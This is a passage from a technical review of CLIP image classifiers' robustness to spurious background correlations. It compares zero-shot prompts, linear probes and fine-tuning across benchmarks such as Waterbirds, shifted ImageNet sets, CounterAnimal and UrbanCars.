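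On Waterbirds, the mixture did no better than the better of its two components. With ViT-L/14 it scored 65.9%, the same as the probe. With ResNet-50 it scored 49.8%, which matches the zero-shot figure in a table in Zhang and Ré's appendix. Their main table gives 36.6% for zero-shot, but they write that no mixture beat zero-shot classification on this dataset. In both cases the best value of $\alpha$ was probably at one end of the range. The ordinary probe and the plain prompt both associate waterbirds with water, so combining them does not correct their main error.

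Mixing also raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on CIFAR-10.02 to 58.2%, compared with 39.1% for zero-shot and 51.3% for the probe. On Living-17, the mixture merely matched the probe for both encoders.

Zhang and Ré chose $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. Without these labels, a user would probably choose $\alpha$ by average accuracy on data that resembles the training set. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, average accuracy was 94.7% for the probe and 88.6% for the mixture, so this method would favour the probe and lose most of the benefit for blond men.

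The text weights can also enter during training. One option is to start the probe at $\hat w_c$ and stop early, much as Yang and colleagues did when they tuned CLIP's projection layers. Another is to add a penalty on the distance from the text weights:

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_{\text{probe}}(y_i\mid x_i)+\mu\sum_c\lVert w_c-\hat w_c\rVert^2.$$

A large $\mu$ keeps the classifier close to the prompts, and a small one lets it become an ordinary probe. If the training images do not vary along some direction of the embedding, changing the classifier's weights along it does not help separate them, so the penalty keeps the prompts' weights there. This should help on CelebA, where CLIP appears to lack the link between gender and hair colour that a probe would learn from the training images. On Waterbirds the penalty would pull the probe toward text weights that already favour water,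 so correcting those weights first would make more sense.

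## Comparisons on shifted versions of ImageNet

To test robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet, researchers build a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, from prompts or from labelled images, and measure its accuracy on other collections of images from the same classes. Zero-shot CLIP beats a probe on four of the five usual collections. Many people believe, mainly because of such tests, that zero-shot CLIP is robust and that training a classifier on labelled images loses some of that robustness. But the tests don't divide the images into groups, and only one of the five collections varies backgrounds on purpose, while also varying other things.

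### The test sets

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the paper that introduced WiSE-FT, use these five sets:

| Test set | Pictures | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | No deliberate change |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | Change along with the style |
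| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | Mostly blank |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual places and positions; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Varied on purpose |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Uncontrolled |

ObjectNet comes closest to testing the effect of context, but its objects appear in uncommon orientations and viewpoints as well as uncommon locations, according to *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a family of CLIP-style encoders from Meta. ImageNet-Sketch removes most backgrounds, but it also removes color and texture. Misleading backgrounds may have caused some of the ResNet-50 errors used to select ImageNet-A's images, but the selection process didn't identify the cause of each error.

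### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too, so comparing raw accuracies mixes robustness with general skill. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that separates them. Take many conventional models trained only on ImageNet, and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts their accuracy on the shifted set from their accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

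$$\rho(f)=\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose conventional models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet get 45% on a shifted set, and those with 85% get 60%. A zero-shot classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet and 70% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 70 − 45 = 25 points. A probe that scores 85% and 68% has an effective robustness of 68 − 60 = 8 points. The probe's effective robustness is 17 points lower, although its accuracy on the shifted set is only 2 points lower. The other 15 points come from its higher ImageNet accuracy, which raises its expected accuracy on the shifted set from 45% to 60%. The same paper calls the change in accuracy on the shifted set, here −2 points, relative robustness. For someone who will use the classifier on shifted images, those 2 points should matter more than the 17.

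Zero-shot CLIP does very well on effective robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that two CLIP models lie above the trend on every natural ImageNet shift it tests, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds zero-shot CLIP substantially above the trend on the average of the five sets. Because ImageNet-A's images were selected so that a ResNet-50 fails on them, *Accuracy on the Line* fits the ImageNet-A trend in two pieces, one on each side of ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy.

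CLIP's robustness to these shifts may have little to do with prompts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes it to the distribution of CLIP's training data, rather than to language supervision or the amount of data. Randomly discarding part of a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same. If that is right, much of the benefit should be in the encoder, and a linear probe should keep it.

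### What the probe gained and lost

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports results for zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe, both using ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to the ImageNet training set. Wortsman and colleagues repeated the comparison and added full fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder's weights.

| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
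|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP paper | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| Probe, original CLIP paper | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Zero-shot, Wortsman and colleagues | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Probe, Wortsman and colleagues | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |

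*Accuracy in percent.*

In the original paper, the probe gained 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2. It lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. The average over the five shifted sets fell only from 73.3% to 71.8% because the gain on ImageNetV2 offset part of the losses.

The probe still did far better than conventional networks. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on an image encoder that Meta trained without captions, reports 58.4% on ImageNet-R for a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained with labels on an extended ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP scores about 30 points higher than that network, and the probe about 25 points higher.

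Probes trained on few images are easier to compare with prompts. With 16 labelled images per class, a CLIP probe matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is less robust on the shifted sets. Since the two have the same ImageNet accuracy, the curve $\beta$ predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so the probe's lower robustness comes from lower accuracy on the shifted sets.

The original CLIP paper argues that a zero-shot classifier should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, because it never trained on that dataset for the task. The paper notes in a footnote that the classifier can still exploit spurious correlations shared by the pretraining and test data. It leaves open whether the probe's 9.2-point gain comes mainly from spurious correlations.

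Part of the gain comes from learning ImageNet's labeling conventions rather than from spurious correlations. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A probe learns from examples what the annotators meant by each name, while a prompt has only the name. Knowing these conventions raises accuracy on ImageNet and probably on ImageNetV2, but helps less on datasets that lack the ambiguous classes. It would therefore lower average effective robustness without changing how the classifier uses backgrounds.

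But labelling conventions don't easily explain why accuracy fell on four of the sets. For that to happen, the probe's weights must fit ImageNet photographs at the expense of other pictures. Background cues, textures, colors or typical camera angles could be responsible.

### Probes compared with full fine-tuning

A second claim, often confused with the first, is that linear probes tend to be more robust than fully fine-tuned networks. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, where they tested several pretrained encoders on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate on average on data like the training set (85.1% against 82.9%), but probes were more accurate on average on shifted data (66.2% against 59.3%).

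The ImageNet experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/16. The linear probe scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R and 45.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 52.4% and 27.8% for fine-tuning. It also did better on ImageNet-Sketch, by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning did better on ImageNet itself and, by 1.8 points, on ImageNetV2.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. It changes how the network handles inputs like the training data but not how it handles other inputs, so the two become inconsistent. For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, so it already equals the correct output. A classifier multiplies this feature by a number $v$, and every training example has $x_2=0$.

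A probe keeps the feature and learns $v=1$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning adjusts $b_1$, $b_2$ and $v$ together. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always zero in training, so $b_2$ stays at 1. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are small, training ends at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training examples perfectly. But it outputs 0.79 for the input $(0,1)$, when the correct output is 1.

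In this account, the damage depends on where the classifier layer $v$ starts. If $v$ is already good, it needs little change, so the features change little too. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a probe first and then fine-tuned, which raised average accuracy on shifted data to 68.9%, above the probe alone. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from the zero-shot weights. Their fine-tuned network trailed the probe by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 18.2 points in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, although the encoders also differ in size.

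Robustness also depends on the training settings. Wortsman and colleagues report that switching between two learning rates changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points. Probes are therefore more robust than fine-tuning under common training settings, but carefully chosen settings can reverse this.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues also has limited use for spurious correlations. It assumes that the correct output is an exact linear function of good features, and that the training data vary along every direction those features encode. When a training set has no exceptions to the correlation, as in the runs where Zaazou and Thomas's ordinary probes did much worse than prompts, the data do not vary along the direction that separates bird from background, so the guarantee for the probe does not apply. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature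 Distortion and Simplicity Bias* adds that adapted models are also influenced by a preference for the simplest predictive feature, which could well be a background.

Kumar and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a zero-shot classifier, so these results don't show that the probe is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP, the probe and full fine-tuning, which averaged 73.4%, 72.6% and 68.6% respectively over the five shifted sets. Without ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP leads the probe by 2.4 points. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot classifier and the probe equally raised the five-set average to 75.9%.

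### Newer encoders

Zero-shot accuracy has risen a great deal since 2021. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the original CLIP ViT-L/14 at 75.5% on ImageNet and 69.9% on ObjectNet, and the largest SigLIP 2 model at 85.0% and 88.0%.

*Perception Encoder* gives zero-shot accuracy for several large encoders, and *DINOv3* gives the accuracy of ImageNet-trained probes on the same encoders, so the two papers can be used together to check whether prompts still beat probes. One of the encoders, ViT-22B, is a Google network trained on labelled images. Its zero-shot version, LiT-22B, pairs the frozen network with a text encoder trained to match it.

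| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 85.9 → 89.5 | 80.9 → 83.2 | 96.0 → 94.3 | – | 87.6 → 74.3 | 90.1 → 83.8 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 83.9 → 87.9 | 78.2 → 79.3 | 95.6 → 85.2 | 74.3 → 64.0 | 83.6 → 71.9 | 88.9 → 81.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 → 89.1 | 79.8 → 81.6 | 96.6 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 71.8 | 88.0 → 78.6 | 90.5 → 84.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 → 89.3 | 80.2 → 81.6 | 96.5 → 92.2 | 76.5 → 71.9 | 88.2 → 80.2 | 92.6 → 89.0 |

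*Accuracy in percent, zero-shot → probe.*

In every row, as with the original CLIP, the probe gains on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and loses on the other four sets. The ImageNet gain is smaller than with the original CLIP, at about 4 points, and the losses are larger, averaging 5.1 points with Perception Encoder and 6.3 with SigLIP 2, compared with 3.3 with the original CLIP.

These pairs are less clean than the comparisons from 2021, because different teams measured the two sides:

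- Image sizes differ. SigLIP 2 used 384-pixel images for the prompts and 512-pixel images for the probe. EVA-CLIP used 336 and 448 pixels, and its large losses may partly reflect a size it was not trained for. Perception Encoder used 448 pixels on both sides.
- The probes may use a different embedding from the prompts. *DINOv3* describes training them on the class token, a summary vector inside the transformer. The largest Perception Encoder has no such token, and SigLIP 2 builds its embedding by pooling the patches.
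- Meta's researchers used average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and these five shifted sets to guide Perception Encoder's training recipe. Heavier cropping and changes of brightness and color, among other adjustments, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.
- The *DINOv3* evaluation tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each probe and kept the one with the best ImageNet accuracy, which may not be the best under shift.

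Class names complicate the comparison on ObjectNet, the set of most interest here. A zero-shot classifier can use ObjectNet's own class names, while a probe predicts ImageNet classes, which must then be matched to ObjectNet's. Wortsman and colleagues note that using ObjectNet's names can raise zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points. *DINOv3* lists zero-shot CLIP at 72.3% on ObjectNet, while Wortsman and colleagues report 69.1%. The model appears to be the same, since its other scores in the two papers agree to within 0.2 points. A few points of the 8- to 13-point losses in the table may therefore come from class names.

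DINOv3 encoders are trained without captions, yet a probe on the largest one scores 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 79.0% on ObjectNet, within about a point of the Perception Encoder probe. A much smaller DINOv3 model, paired with a text encoder trained to match it, scores 93.0% on ImageNet-R and 80.5% on ObjectNet in zero-shot classification. It beats the larger model's probe on both sets but trails it by 6 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on ImageNet-A.

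*CanViT* (2026) supports the general level of these probe results, though it doesn't test the shifted sets. Its probes on five smaller DINOv3 models match or exceed the published accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation images. Comparisons between encoders need caution because, according to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), DINOv3's pretraining images were retrieved for their similarity to a set of unlisted datasets, with no documented removal of test images. Any overlap with the test sets could inflate DINOv3's scores.

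### Why the role of backgrounds stays unclear

A probe's drop in accuracy on a shifted set combines several effects, and the usual results don't separate them because they give only one accuracy per set. Suppose one classifier loses 10 points on ObjectNet because of unusual orientations and 2 because of unusual places, while another loses 4 and 8. Both end up 12 points lower, but the second relies much more on context. Telling them apart would require pictures in which only the location changes, or labels for every factor that changed.

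The pictures also vary in difficulty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each picture by how easily a model confuses it with other classes. The shifted sets it studies contain more confusable pictures, which accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Spurious cues partly explain why a picture is confusable. Some, such as a sea background, point toward one class (ships), while others point weakly toward several. But a picture can also be hard because the object is small, partly hidden or similar to another class.

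*Spawrious* (2023) points out that, unlike Waterbirds, common benchmarks for domain shifts, such as those between photographs taken in different years, have no explicit spurious correlation built in. The shifted versions of ImageNet don't either. A painting of a tench may still show someone holding the fish, so a classifier that relies on the person would label it correctly. ObjectNet can't reveal that shortcut either, because its classes are household objects and include no fish.

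The training data also differ. An ImageNet probe learns from over a million photographs in which most classes appear in many settings, so its results are weak evidence about a probe trained on a few thousand birds with a 95% correlation between bird type and background. The results do show that a probe can lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures even when its training set is large and varied. Measuring how much of that loss comes from backgrounds requires photographs of each class sorted by setting, as in CounterAnimal, a collection of animal pictures.

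## Natural photographs and surveys of many encoders

Waterbirds images are composites, and a pasted bird may be easier or harder to tell from its background than a bird in an ordinary photograph. Tests on unedited photographs consistently show that zero-shot CLIP loses accuracy when animals appear in unusual places, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the background. There is much less evidence about probes, and the largest survey of encoders tested only prompts.

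### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal to find natural backgrounds that mislead CLIP. They chose animals from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then sorted the rest into 14 types of background, such as snow, water, grass and tree.

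They then classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept an animal if accuracy on it differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its hard group. The resulting dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

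Some of the differences are large. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Accuracy also dropped for other CLIP encoders, which were not used in the selection.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
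| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

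*Zero-shot accuracy in percent; drop in percentage points.*

Networks trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than the CLIP models. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy on the hard photographs against accuracy on the easy ones and fitted one line to the CLIP models and another to the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet networks were more robust by this measure, whereas CLIP models usually show higher effective robustness on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

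### What the selection does to the comparison

Wang and colleagues deliberately used a CLIP model to choose the photographs, because they wanted to find CLIP's own shortcuts. This biases the comparison against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is biased against ImageNet networks because its images were chosen from a ResNet-50's mistakes. The result is good evidence that CLIP has shortcuts that ImageNet networks share only in part, but poor evidence that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general, since a set chosen from their mistakes might well show the opposite.

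Chance also affects the selection. Suppose a class had 150 photographs on each of two backgrounds, and CLIP had a 60% chance of classifying each photograph correctly, whatever the background. The two measured accuracies would still differ by more than 5 points in over a third of such classes, and the average difference in those classes would be about 8 points. With more backgrounds, the gap between the best and worst would be larger. But chance can't plausibly produce an average drop of 30 points. The drops for the other two ViT-B/32 encoders are 6 or 7 points smaller, which roughly indicates how much of the drop was specific to the model used for the selection.

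A harder problem is that animals behave differently in different places. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched. A dung beetle on someone's hand is probably closer to the camera than one on the ground. Natural photographs with different backgrounds therefore tend to differ in pose, distance and viewpoint as well. The composites in Waterbirds avoid this problem.

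The comparison is also weak evidence about linear probes, because an ImageNet network differs from zero-shot CLIP in its encoder as well as its classifier. CounterAnimal's classes come from ImageNet, so an ImageNet-trained probe on CLIP could classify the photographs without further training. Comparing the probe's drop in accuracy with the drop for prompts on the same encoder would show directly whether training on labelled images had weakened CLIP's associations.

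### Attention to the animal and errors about the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal have little to do with backgrounds. Their method divides an image's patches into clusters with similar embeddings, such as the bird, the water and the reeds. It then prevents the encoder's summary token from reading one cluster at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to a prompt falls. If $s$ is the original cosine and $s_k$ the cosine without cluster $k$, the importance of the cluster is

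$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

A segmentation model outlines the object, and Agarwal and colleagues count a prediction as background-driven or foreground-driven according to where the important clusters lie relative to that outline. For foreground-driven errors, they also ask GPT-4o whether the predicted class looks like the correct one, as a cheetah looks like a jaguar.

With a CLIP ViT-B/16, the error rate was 32.1% on the easy photographs and 46.6% on the hard ones. The figures for background-driven errors were 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. If these are shares of the errors, as the other percentages in the paper suggest, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, a difference that accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Confusion between similar classes made up 60.4% of errors on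 CounterAnimal. Agarwal and colleagues point to viewpoint, scale and pose as other causes, noting, for example, that flamingos' poses differ between the easy and hard photographs.

These counts probably understate the effect of the background. The importance scores explain the similarity to the predicted class, while the answer depends on the difference between two classes. Take a polar bear and two prompts, with invented contributions to each cosine:

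| Part of the picture | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| The bear | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Grass | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Snow | 0.020 | 0.005 |

On snow, "polar bear" wins by 0.270 to 0.250. On grass, "brown bear" wins by 0.265 to 0.255, so the background has changed the answer. The method would still count this as a foreground-driven error, because the bear supplies 92% of the winning similarity, and GPT-4o would probably label it a confusion between similar animals. A small contribution from the background is most likely to decide the answer when species are similar, so an error can be both a confusion between similar animals and an effect of the background.

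### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues made the COVAR benchmark to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives, and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. Each of the resulting 33,000 pictures has 11 altered versions, which change its scale, viewpoint, position, orientation or crop, bringing the total to 396,000 pictures.

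Changing only the background lowered the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. A few classes barely changed, while others lost more than 50 points. The average loss is larger than the difference between the easy and hard groups of CounterAnimal, and it is hard to reconcile with the small number of background-driven errors found there with the same method.

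Two differences between the datasets may explain part of it. CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds are places where the animals do occur, while many of COVAR's settings are far stranger. The editing model may also have altered the objects or left visible traces, which would lower accuracy on any background. Testing on pictures edited to place each object in its usual setting would show how much of the 23.8 points comes from editing.

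Spurious correlations seem to be less of a problem in natural photographs of everyday objects. In the 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy of 88.4% on NICO, a collection that sorts photographs by object and context. Accuracy dropped sharply only for a few combinations, such as cars in water, which CLIP sometimes classified as ships. An average over many classes can therefore hide a strong reliance on context in a few of them.

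### Probes on natural photographs

Zaazou and Thomas trained probes on CounterAnimal and on NICO++, a larger collection of the same kind. On CounterAnimal, they used two pairs of similar birds, bramblings versus bulbuls and ptarmigans versus prairie chickens. In the training set, each type of bird appeared on only one kind of background. The test set combined photographs with these pairings reversed and a fifth of the photographs with the original pairings, which they had held out from training. They repeated the experiment ten times because the sets are small, and they weighted the two classes equally, so a preference for the more common bird should not explain the results.

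Retraining the encoders to ignore backgrounds, as was done for Waterbirds, raised worst-group accuracy on CounterAnimal by more than 10 points. The improvement carried over from composites to natural photographs, so the encoders had learned something more general than how to handle pasted edges.

The vehicle tests on NICO++ followed the same design. For example, all the training cars were on grass and all the training trucks were on water. For cars against trucks, retraining a LAION-trained CLIP ConvNeXt raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points, even though the retraining images contained no trucks. This figure must refer to the probe, because the gain with prompts on the same encoder was only 6.6 points, from 56.5% to 63.1%. An encoder that represents less of the background thus helps a probe much more than a prompt when the probe's training images show each class on only one background.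 Waterbirds showed the same pattern.

Prompts also did poorly on the unmodified encoders. SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy for bramblings and bulbuls was 36.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and retraining raised it to 56.7%. But the hard photographs put prompts at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues picked them from a zero-shot classifier's errors. NICO++ was not selected this way, so it allows a fairer comparison of prompts with probes.

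In both sets of experiments, the probe's training data also contain no exceptions to the correlation, which is the hardest case for the probe. On Waterbirds, exceptions in 5% of the training images were enough for the probe to outperform the prompt. It is still unclear whether a few natural photographs of subjects in unusual places would have the same effect, but this could be tested with images from CounterAnimal and NICO++.

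### A survey of 194 zero-shot models

Sarridis and colleagues tested far more encoders than anyone else, but only with prompts. Their 194 models come from 16 families, have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and were trained on datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They compare the models' ImageNet accuracy with their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

The UrbanCars pictures are composites with two spurious attributes, the scene and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Combined with the two types of car, these attributes make eight groups.

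The table gives Spearman's rank correlations between model size and accuracy. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a value of 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the pretraining dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

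Larger models are usually better on ImageNet and CelebA, but model size is almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicts it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models that both score about 83% on ImageNet reached 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. The size of the pretraining dataset is a moderately good predictor on all three datasets.

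The near-zero correlation for model size depends somewhat on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their own prompts with 80 standard templates, it rose to 0.19 across 194 models, which is weak but not zero. The correlation for data size rose to 0.49 and remained the stronger of the two.

Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and second object both matched the car, and 0.49 when only the background conflicted. The correlation fell to 0.25 when only the second object conflicted and to 0.16 when both did. The benefit of a larger model therefore weakens mainly when objects such as traffic lights and cows conflict with the car. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models exploit context better, which would help when the context matches and hurt when it doesn't. If so, the effect seems to come more from nearby objects than from the background.

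### Matched comparisons of model size

Larger models tend to have newer designs and better training data, so a correlation with size across all 194 models also reflects those differences. Sarridis and colleagues therefore formed 11 sets of vision transformers that differ in size but share a family, pretraining dataset, image resolution and patch size. These sets contain 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, with an average change of +2.6 points over all 26. On CelebA it was worse in 16, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points.

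The decline in that last average comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose nine comparisons average −14.9 points. The other 17 average +1.5. Within the SigLIP families, moving from the base model to the large one lowered worst-group accuracy all five times, by 10 to 48 points. The largest fall was for SigLIP 2 at a resolution of 256 pixels, from 82.4% to 34.4%. Most of the UrbanCars figures are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 images per group and a standard error of about 4 points, so sampling error cannot account for a 48-point fall.

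Greater reliance on the context could explain it, but so could a stronger bias toward one of the two answers, like zero-shot CLIP's bias toward "landbird" on Waterbirds. Publishing each model's accuracy on all eight groups would distinguish between the two explanations.

On CounterAnimal, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that larger encoders lost less accuracy on the hard photographs, while more pretraining data made little difference. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points with ViT-B/16 to 10.6 with the largest model. Increasing the data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by only 0.9 points with ViT-B/16 and 1.6 with ViT-L/14.

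Part of this advantage for large models comes from measuring the drop in percentage points. A fixed shift in the scores lowers accuracy by fewer points at 88% than at 73%, because fewer images lie near the decision boundary. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the drops for the LAION-2B models correspond to shifts of 0.54 standard deviations for ViT-B/16 and 0.42 for the largest model. By this measure, the largest model's drop is about a quarter smaller than ViT-B/16's, instead of half. For OpenAI's encoders, the shift is slightly larger with ViT-L/14 (0.52) than with ViT-B/16 (0.45), although the drop in points is smaller. Larger encoders clearly recognize more animals on unusual backgrounds, but the evidence that the background affects them less is weak.

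### Pretraining data and curation

Both studies report that encoders trained on carefully selected data do better. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 lost 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, and 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, which is larger and more loosely filtered.

The evidence from UrbanCars is less clear. Sarridis and colleagues compare models trained on two datasets of roughly equal size, the curated DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. The DFNDR-2B models averaged 78.7% on the worst group, and the CommonCrawl models averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation. But DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, which has its own model designs and training method, and the CommonCrawl average includes several very large models. The two smaller CommonCrawl encoders scored about 70%, and three larger ones scored between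 26.8% and 55.6%.

Comparing encoders of the same size gives a better idea of what the data contribute. These are the worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars that Sarridis and colleagues list for the base-size CLIP transformers:

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 |
| MetaCLIP-400M (curated) | 71.2 | 54.4 |
| DataComp-1B (curated) | 61.2 | 70.4 |
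| LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Pretraining data evidently matters, but neither its size nor its curation predicts much about a particular encoder. Five times as much LAION data added 14 points with ViT-B/32 but less than 1 with ViT-B/16. Curated data has no consistent advantage either. In another comparison, models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered pool of the same size both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although worst-group accuracy on CelebA was much higher with curated data (81.1% against 52.7%).

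OpenAI's encoders do worst in both columns. Many comparisons of probes and prompts used these encoders, so prompts' disadvantage in those studies may be larger than it would be with a newer encoder.

### The missing comparison across encoders

A survey of prompts cannot show how probes would respond to the same differences between encoders. Setlur and colleagues give one reason to expect probes to respond differently. In their experiments, larger encoders improved probes trained for group robustness but not zero-shot classification of the label. This fits their theory, in which the prompt's weights stay tied to the background.

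Their result concerns probes trained to protect the worst group, and ordinary probes may not benefit in the same way. Zaazou and Thomas trained ordinary probes on ViT-B/16 encoders from four pretraining datasets, using a version of Waterbirds whose training images show each class on only one background. Worst-group accuracy ranged only from 19.6% to 22.3%, a smaller spread than the 5-point difference between two of their measurements of the LAION encoder. In this setting, the choice of encoder seems to matter little, at least among these four. The differences could be much larger if some training images broke the pattern.

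No study appears to have tested both prompts and ordinary probes on the same large collection of encoders and reported the results by group. The widest paired comparison on such benchmarks, by Zhu and colleagues, covers five encoders. Computing is not much of an obstacle to a larger comparison, because the encoders stay frozen. Sarridis and colleagues ran their whole survey on a single consumer graphics card, and fitting a linear layer takes little extra computing once an encoder has embedded the training images. Training each probe at several strengths of correlation would also show whether the encoders that do best with prompts do best with probes too, and how many exceptions to the correlation a probe needs in its training data before it outperforms the prompt.
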